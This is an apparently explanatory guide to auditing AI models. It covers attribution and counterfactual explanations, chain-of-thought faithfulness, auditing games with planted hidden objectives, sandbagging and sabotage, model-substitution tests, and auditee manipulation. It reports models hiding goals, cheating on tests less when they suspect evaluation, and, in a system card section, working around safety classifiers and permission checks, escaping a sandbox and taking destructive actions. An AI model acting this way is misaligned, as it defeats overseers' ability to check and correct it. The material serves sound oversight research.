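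For any moderately flexible class of models, including neural networks, a complete and linear attribution method can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. An auditor might, for example, use the rule "if income has a positive attribution, a raise would increase the score". In the worst case, the auditor would reach that conclusion as often when it is false as when it is true.

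An attribution summarizes the model's behavior across the whole comparison group, but the effect of a small raise depends on how the model behaves near one applicant's income. A flexible model's output can rise or fall there while the attributions stay the same.

The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. If the auditor knows that a model is linear, the attribution for income is the model's weight on income multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average, as Lundberg and Lee show. The auditor can then work out the effect of any raise. Even so, an applicant with average income gets an attribution of zero, however large the weight is. Auditors also seldom have a guarantee that a commercial model is linear.

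Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model to test it directly. Repeated queries can outperform more complicated attribution methods. One of their examples needs roughly 20,000 queries, about half as many as Vohra and Ravikiran sent in their bias audit of five LLMs. Attributions are still useful for suggesting what to test, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts.

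### The smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender turns down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a case, a program searches for an altered application x′ that minimizes

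λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one and y′ is the desired score. The distance d measures how much the application has changed. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual directly predicts the effect of a change, and an auditor can check it with a single query. But it covers only one applicant and one change, with everything else held constant. A higher income might come with a new job, and the lender might count the short time in that job against the applicant.

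The same decision usually has many counterfactuals. Suppose the lender with two postcodes approves scores of 0.4 or more. The high earner in A would have been approved with a lower income, and also with an address in B. The lender could truthfully report the income counterfactual and leave out the address one. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual in which someone's race changes shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

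They demonstrate this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one Black student who scored 28 on the exam, the explanation was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. The explanations for white students never included a change of race, so an auditor who read only those would have missed the bias.

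The choice of distance measure also affects the results. With a measure that ignored the different scales of grades and exam scores, the program produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. Although Wachter and colleagues advocate explanations of single decisions, they think large-scale statistics are generally better at uncovering systematic bias.

An auditee can also supply explanations that look innocent while its system decides on other grounds. Auditors usually respond by testing the explanations against new queries that the auditee did not choose. If the lender attributes its refusals to income, the auditor can hold income fixed, vary the postcode and see whether the decisions change.

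### An LLM's account of its own reasoning

Many LLMs produce a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor with access to the trace can read it as a plain English explanation without extra software. But the trace is also an output of the model, and it may leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

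The standard test plants a hint in a question and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question first without hints and then with hints toward a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another LLM judged that their reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

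The models acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These percentages depend on the classifier. A second classifier, which looked for keywords before using any LLM, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 percent instead of 53.9, probably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor without stating that the model had followed the advice.

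Results for the same model also vary between studies. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the higher figure partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Auditors should therefore not treat any of these numbers as a fixed property of the model.

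An auditor who sees only the final answers learns much less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts in Young's study mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. But reasoning text has problems too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, cites researchers who inspected models' activations and found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning.

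Planted hints are artificial, and other tests don't use them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models gave the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justified it each time. The rate reached 13 percent for one commercial model but was only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. This test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it ends in a contradiction, so it would miss a model that consistently favored one group and never mentioned it.

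In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden biases in models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. One LLM reads some of the applications and proposes features that might matter. The software then runs a paired test of each feature on the model being audited. It reports a hidden bias if the feature changes decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cites that feature in at most 30 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

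All seven models tested had at least one hidden bias. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Read alone, either response looked like an ordinary financial argument.

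To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply biases secretly, and the software detected 34 of 40. The software can find only features that the first LLM proposes, and a hidden factor is not necessarily unfair. Conversely, a model may mention a feature that has no effect on its decision. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics but called them irrelevant.

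A model's written reasoning can be useful to an auditor even if it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that full faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, as long as the text helps an observer predict what the model will do. This standard is reasonable for catching an agent that writes down a plan to cheat, but less useful in a discrimination audit, where the deciding factor may never appear in the text.

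Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In pre-release tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute likewise found that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

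The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers test how faithful their models' reasoning is and publish the results where appropriate. It also advises against training the reasoning to "look nice", all else equal, because that could teach a model to write better-looking explanations that are no more accurate.

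## What does access to a model's internals and records add?

Queries, counterfactuals and reasoning traces show what a system outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit also needs white-box access to the model and information from inside the company. Other researchers have since tested part of this argument by hiding flaws in models and measuring which tools help auditors find them. White-box tools have done less well in these tests than one would expect from the argument.

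### What deeper access makes possible

Auditors who have a model's weights can search for failures faster. A program can use the weights to calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output. To fool an image classifier, the program finds the gradient for every pixel, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeats. Without gradients, it has to find useful changes by trial and error. Text is harder because words cannot be changed by small amounts, so programs use gradients to pick promising substitutions and then test them.

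Auditors can sometimes get this benefit without access to the audited model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching for inputs that broke open-source models, which they could inspect, and then using the same inputs on the commercial ones.

An auditor who can read activations can look for information that a model has but doesn't express. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to each user's politics. The auditor could record the activations a₁, a₂, … as the chatbot reads messages from conservative and liberal users, and then fit a probe, a simple classifier such as

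score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

with the numbers w and b chosen to make the score high for one group and low for the other. If no probe can tell the groups apart in new conversations, the model probably doesn't register users' politics, and so is unlikely to pander to them. Black-box tests can only fail to find examples of pandering. A successful probe proves less, because a model can register something without using it. The auditor would still have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the answers change.

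Casper and colleagues also cite several studies in which fine-tuning (further training) on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of an LLM's safety training. This matters most for models that people can download or customers can fine-tune. An auditor can sometimes test for this without the weights, since OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its programming interface.

Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Access to a developer's code and settings can save an auditor weeks of work, and the developer's internal test results show which tests the auditor doesn't need to repeat.

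For the résumé-ranking tool, the access an auditor needs depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The tool scores matched résumés differently | Queries |
| A filter rejects some résumés before the model reads them | Access to each component separately |
| The model infers an applicant's sex | Activations |
| A little more training would bring back a bias that the vendor suppressed | Fine-tuning |
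| The vendor trained the model on biased hiring decisions | Training data |
| The vendor knew about the bias and released the tool anyway | Documents and staff |

Only the first row describes what happens to applicants, and it needs the least access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box results are certain to match the system's behavior on the inputs tested, and that the same test works on any kind of model. A probe's results need more interpretation. The case for deeper access is stronger when the auditor wants to show that a flaw is absent, explain where it came from, or decide who is responsible.

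### Secrets, security and cost

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals could then use without safeguards. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

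They propose several safeguards. A company can let auditors run white-box analyses on its servers through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. The interface needs careful design because the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct a model, even though a small sample of the weights is not. Alternatively, auditors can develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, and the company can then run the tests on the real model and data.

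Auditors can also work on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws can punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for American financial auditors. Companies already risk leaks from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

These replies address leaks better than cost. Someone has to pay for on-site inspectors and for engineers to build the interface. In 2024, how to design an interface that was comprehensive, flexible and secure was still an open research problem. Staged access would save money, because auditors would start with queries and get more access only if the results looked suspicious. But a flaw that queries cannot find would never trigger the next stage, so for the most serious risks it would be safer to agree on white-box tests in advance.

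### Auditing games

An auditing game is an experiment that tests auditors. A "red team" trains a model to have a flaw, and a "blue team" tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. Because the red team knows the answer, researchers can score the audit, which they can seldom do with a real audit.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could uncover an LLM's hidden objective. A red team gave the LLM the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, a program often used in training to score an LLM's answers, even by exploiting the program's mistakes. The team then trained the LLM to conceal this objective. Three of the four blue teams auditing the LLM found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

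*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the successful work used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognizable topics. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because a model may reveal in a user's voice what it has learned to hide as an assistant. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed.

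*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared levels of access by giving the same blue team of three or four auditors more access in a second phase. A model sandbags when it hides an ability during a test. The red team trained copies of an open LLM to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained harmless copies with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The blue team received five models, two of which were sandbaggers.

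In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes for deception, but could not train the models. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked answers. Training exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance.

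Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a better score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it. That is enough for an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, but finding out whether it was sandbagging requires better methods.

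The probes worked better than black-box methods, but the double negatives caused false positives. A real developer would probably not plant distractions like these unless it wanted to deceive its auditors, so ordinary audits may flag harmless models less often than the audits in this game did.

### Automated auditors

Games with human players are slow, and players cannot replay one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the players with an AI agent. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behavior. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

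The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if another LLM judged at least one guess right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user messages | 53.2% |
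| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. The user-message tool uses the technique from the 2025 game, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. "Assisted" means a second LLM wrote many varied inputs for the agent. Without this help, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used text completion and often chose poor prefills.

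These three are black-box tools, but an ordinary chat window offers none of them. A company could make outside audits much more effective by letting auditors control the exact format of the text they send. This would carry much less risk than sharing the model's weights.

Honesty steering, by contrast, is a white-box tool. It changes the model's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. In this experiment, it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

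Other white-box tools had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but they lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training against confession. With sparse autoencoders, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but it detected the bias in 15 with assisted text completion.

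Sometimes a tool produced good evidence and the agent failed to use it. When the agent audited a model that cheated on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become less common as agents become more capable, so a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the white-box tools.

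In *Pando* (2026), another benchmark of planted behaviors, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the model's explanations were faithful. White-box methods could help more when a model gives no explanation or a misleading one, and *Pando* tests those cases separately.

AuditBench cannot measure false alarms on harmless models, because every model in it has a planted behavior and the scoring does not penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses. Its success rates therefore do not measure how likely an auditor is to reach the right verdict on an unfamiliar model.

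Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They used three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. The audit relied on Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one LLM invents situations and plays the users and software around the target model, while another scores what the target does. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher then had two hours to give a verdict.

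The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97 percent confident in identifying the three saboteurs. Random guessing would get all five right about 1 time in 32. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had also flagged individual transcripts from the other two, including some in which the model stated its intent to sabotage, but these were hard to find among thousands of transcripts showing milder misbehavior. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

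The saboteurs had not learned to hide, so the experiment shows only that the audit can detect fairly obvious ones. An earlier Anthropic agent of the same kind found 7 of 10 planted behaviors in 2025.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

These experiments are useful for real audits only if planted flaws resemble those that ordinary training produces. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They trained small models of about a billion parameters to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favor Italian food or to mention submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so the models showed each habit about equally often.

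White-box tools found the same habit easily in some models and hardly at all in others. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They were generally harder still to find when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

Planting a flaw can also make it artificially hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reexamined 19 of these models and found that some had lost general knowledge or the ability to hold a normal conversation. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely, worked better on models that had kept more knowledge (correlation 0.76). So the success rate on planted flaws could overestimate or underestimate the success rate on natural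 ones.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by studying behaviors that nobody had planted. They collected surprising responses from open models, many of them to real users' prompts, and had an LLM investigate each by editing the prompt. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts because the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

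The researchers then asked another LLM to predict whether a given edit would change a behavior. It made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with a white-box tool as well. They tried three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that had all helped auditors find planted flaws. None of them improved the predictions, whether the predictor came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A planted flaw often shows up in a model's activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt itself. The tools generally detected both the cause and the behavior but almost never connected them. In cases where an edit changed the behavior, the causal link appeared explicitly in one tool's output only 0.6 percent of the time.

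This is the best evidence so far on natural behaviors, and it should lower confidence in these tools, but it doesn't rule out white-box methods in general. The predictor could only read activations, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Every behavior in the study also had a cause that an auditor could find by editing prompts, at one or two dollars per investigation. Auditors most want white-box tools for questions that prompts can't settle, such as whether a model has an unstated motive, and for those questions researchers have no known answers to test the tools against.

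### Alignment audits in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and how the developer tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. About 50 pages describe an alignment assessment, an audit of whether the model acts as its developer intends, including when it could deceive people or escape their control.

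The assessment draws on outputs, internals and records. Anthropic monitored how the model behaved when its staff used it, and reviewed the training data for signs that the model had learned to cheat or lie. It ran an automated behavioral audit and separate honesty tests, and used white-box analyses to check the reliability of the other findings. It also tested how well the model could evade safeguards, for instance by completing a secret task unnoticed or controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Claude also reviewed the assessment.

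The behavioral audit found slightly more misaligned behavior in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, to read files outside it.

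Anthropic says it has used Petri in this assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, because a model may behave differently when a scenario looks like a test.

White-box results in system cards are harder to check. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware of crossing a line. Nobody deliberately put that awareness into the model, so there is no known answer to check the finding against. Karvonen and colleagues note that most such claims in the cards come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

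The audit of Mythos 5.2, released in November, used white-box tools on a larger scale. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored how strongly an internal state, such as suspicion of a test, was tied to what Mythos 5.2 did (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the readings link the state to a specific choice. The output of Karvonen and colleagues' tools almost never included such links, so these scores need independent validation before anyone relies on them heavily.

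Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the alignment assessment as one of four reasons to think the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The other three are the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and the way it trained these models.

Anthropic ran most of the tests in the September card itself, and outside evaluators don't necessarily get white-box access. For example, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, had an unpaid agreement to examine Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. It could query the model and received some company information, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

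METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on how well the model sped up the training of a small LLM and on what Anthropic had told METR. For a broader view of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a later assessment, for which it had much more internal information.

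## Is the audited system the one that people use?

An audit describes the system that the auditor tested, and people may be using a different one. The résumé vendor could update its tool the week after the audit. The vendor could also recognize the auditor's account and give it more careful answers than customers get. If the tool runs on an LLM, the model might detect the test and behave better, without anyone at the vendor intending it. In each case, the auditor's measurements would be accurate, but the conclusion about real applicants could be wrong.

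### Checking which model is running

Most companies that build on an LLM reach it through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text, so they cannot see what runs behind it. The provider may quantize the model, storing its weights less precisely to save money. It may also watermark the answers, train the model further or swap it for a cheaper one. After any of these changes, an earlier audit may no longer apply.

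Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to detect such changes from outputs alone. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference copy of the model, several times each because LLMs vary their answers. A two-sample test then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. It uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

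MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API)

Each S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, where similarity is the share of positions at which both texts have the same character. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 percent of positions on average, two API answers at 14 percent, and a reference answer and an API answer at 11 percent. The MMD is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.04. If the API served the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

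To check whether chance could explain the difference, a program can shuffle all the answers into two new sets, recalculate the MMD and repeat this many times. The auditor concludes that the models differ if the original MMD is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

This similarity measure ignores meaning, but it works with few samples. A test that counted only identical answers would eventually detect any difference, but it would need many more samples because long answers almost never repeat exactly. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantization and watermarking. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization, from 32 bits per weight to 16. It also had a better than even chance of detecting a single training pass over 1,000 new examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts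 came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint here is one company's API for one model. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say the company did not see the results before publication.

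A failed test shows a difference but doesn't explain it or show that the answers are worse. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But across providers, the size of this difference was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding problems.

The same test can detect version drift, meaning changes in a service over time. The résumé auditor would save the tool's answers in April and compare them with its answers to the same prompts in September. An auditor who repeats the comparison every week needs to correct for repeated testing, as in any continuous audit.

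Substitution is a larger problem among companies that resell access to other companies' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers with a fingerprinting program, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to selected questions. Eleven appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. For example, the "GPT-5" sold by two resellers resembled a small open model from China.

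The fingerprints missed some important differences. Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent on a set of medical exam questions, while the three resellers' versions scored about 37 percent. The program nevertheless identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. An auditor should therefore also compare the endpoints on the task that matters to users.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of both methods on six endpoints they built, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. Fingerprinting had a false alarm rate of 3 percent and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Model equality testing had a similar false alarm rate, 4.7 percent, but missed 18.7 percent of substitutions.

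A newer test is cheaper and appears more sensitive. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to make trivial choices, such as picking a number at random. Models have favorites, and the favorites differ from model to model. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models are the same. The test combines the five with

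T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π

The tangent makes a very small p-value count heavily. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and one gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005, which is strong evidence of a difference. A plain average would be 0.4. This helps when two models differ on only one of the five questions.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models and detected most of them reliably. For four models they studied more closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. However, even a minor change of settings could make the genuine model fail. A failed test is therefore a good reason to ask the provider what changed and perhaps to repeat the audit, but it does not prove fraud.

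### When the auditee knows who is asking

Output tests depend on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. A dishonest provider could recognize the auditor's queries and send only those to the genuine model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out that regulators generally have to announce an audit in advance. It also cites criticism of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly behaved differently before and during the study.

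An audit is manipulation-proof if its result stays accurate for any model that gives the same answers the auditor received. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced the idea to deal with companies that change their model after the audit. The auditor starts with a list of all the models the company might have. Each answer rules out the models that would have answered differently, and the auditor keeps querying until all the remaining models are about equally fair.

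Suppose an employer's tool selects every applicant who has a minimum number of years of experience, and the auditor knows only that the minimum is between 1 and 10 years. The auditor can use data on past applicants to calculate the gap between men's and women's selection rates for each possible minimum.

| Query | Answer | Cut-offs still possible | Possible gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 10 years | 1 to 15 points |
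| Applicant with 5 years | Select | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 8 points |
| Applicant with 3 years | Reject | 4 or 5 years | 6 to 8 points |

After two queries, the auditor can report a gap of 7 points and be wrong by at most 1, even if the employer switches between the two remaining cut-offs. If that error is acceptable, the auditor doesn't need to learn the exact cut-off.

Yan and Zhang also work out which query to ask next. If V is the set of models still possible and ε is the acceptable error, the number of further queries needed in the worst case is

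Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps in V span no more than 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + the smallest value, over all queries, of the larger Cost that either answer would leave, otherwise

For each possible query, the auditor considers which answer would leave the most queries still to make, then picks the query for which that number is smallest. No other non-random method can guarantee an accurate result with fewer queries in the worst case. Calculating the best query takes too long in practice, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster randomized method that needs only somewhat more queries.

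Random sampling gives a good estimate of the current gap but may not be manipulation-proof. Suppose a model is flexible enough to treat each of 200 female applicants independently, and an auditor asks about 100 of them at random. The company could later change its decisions on the other 100, shifting women's selection rate by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any earlier answer.

Choosing queries carefully cannot solve this problem for very flexible models, because each answer rules out so little. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) compared common models for tabular data and found that manipulability was closely tied to a model's capacity, the range of patterns it can fit. The paper argues that regulators need more than black-box access. Its experiments covered only yes-or-no classifiers, but LLMs are far more flexible, so the problem is probably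 worse for them.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider a company that gives the auditor false answers during the audit. To catch this, the auditor can use prior knowledge of how an honest model would answer. But a company that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that look both fair and honest, so a public test set doesn't protect against a company willing to cheat.

A private test set can help the auditor detect manipulated answers. Before auditing the ranking tool, for example, the auditor could ask experienced recruiters to judge 1,000 résumés and keep their verdicts secret from the vendor. If the vendor changes some of the tool's answers to make it look fair, the changed set of answers will probably disagree with the recruiters more often than the original set would. The auditor sets a limit on disagreement and treats anything above it as a sign of manipulation.

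In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four cases, which involved detecting smiles. Smiles are easy to recognize, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. Hiring is much harder to judge, and even honest tools would often disagree with the recruiters.

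These figures assume that the company can identify all the auditor's queries and see them together before answering any. An auditor can make this harder by sending queries gradually from ordinary accounts. The auditor could also test directly for special treatment by running a two-sample test on the answers given to the official audit account and those given to an ordinary customer's account.

Manipulation is easier when the auditee supplies the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can pick a sample that looks representative and passes a fairness test even though its full dataset fails. The paper advises auditors not to let the auditee choose the sample freely, and to make the sample as large as possible.

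### Models that respond to the tester

A model can also treat an auditor differently without any instruction from its developer. In *user awareness in frontier models*, published by the research group Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether Claude's behavior depends on who the user seems to be. They created 280 user identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. Claude saw the user's email address and a short note with their name and occupation, much as it might in Anthropic's coding tool.

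For each identity, the researchers measured how confident Claude was that it would act as it said in an ethical dilemma, how likely it thought it was to solve hard problems, how it graded other answers, and how it handled borderline requests. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its behavior with the AI figures than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident about solving the problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

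These averages are small, but some individuals had much larger effects. With the identity of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the identity of the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. The researchers also tested 24 models from six families with Askell's identity. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence in their own behavior, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

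Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 percent), according to an LLM judge. Auditors can test whether identity affects a model's behavior by repeating part of the audit under different identities. This matters most for well-known researchers who use their own accounts, but invented names and companies can also mislead auditors, because a model may treat real people differently.

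Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, is harder to deal with. One way to measure its effect is to tell the model about the test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

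This comparison used only one task, and the post calls its results tentative. In wider tests, peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models in obvious traps but seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak scoring systems about as often as Opus 5.5. An auditor who relied on obvious traps would have judged Fable 5.2 too favorably.

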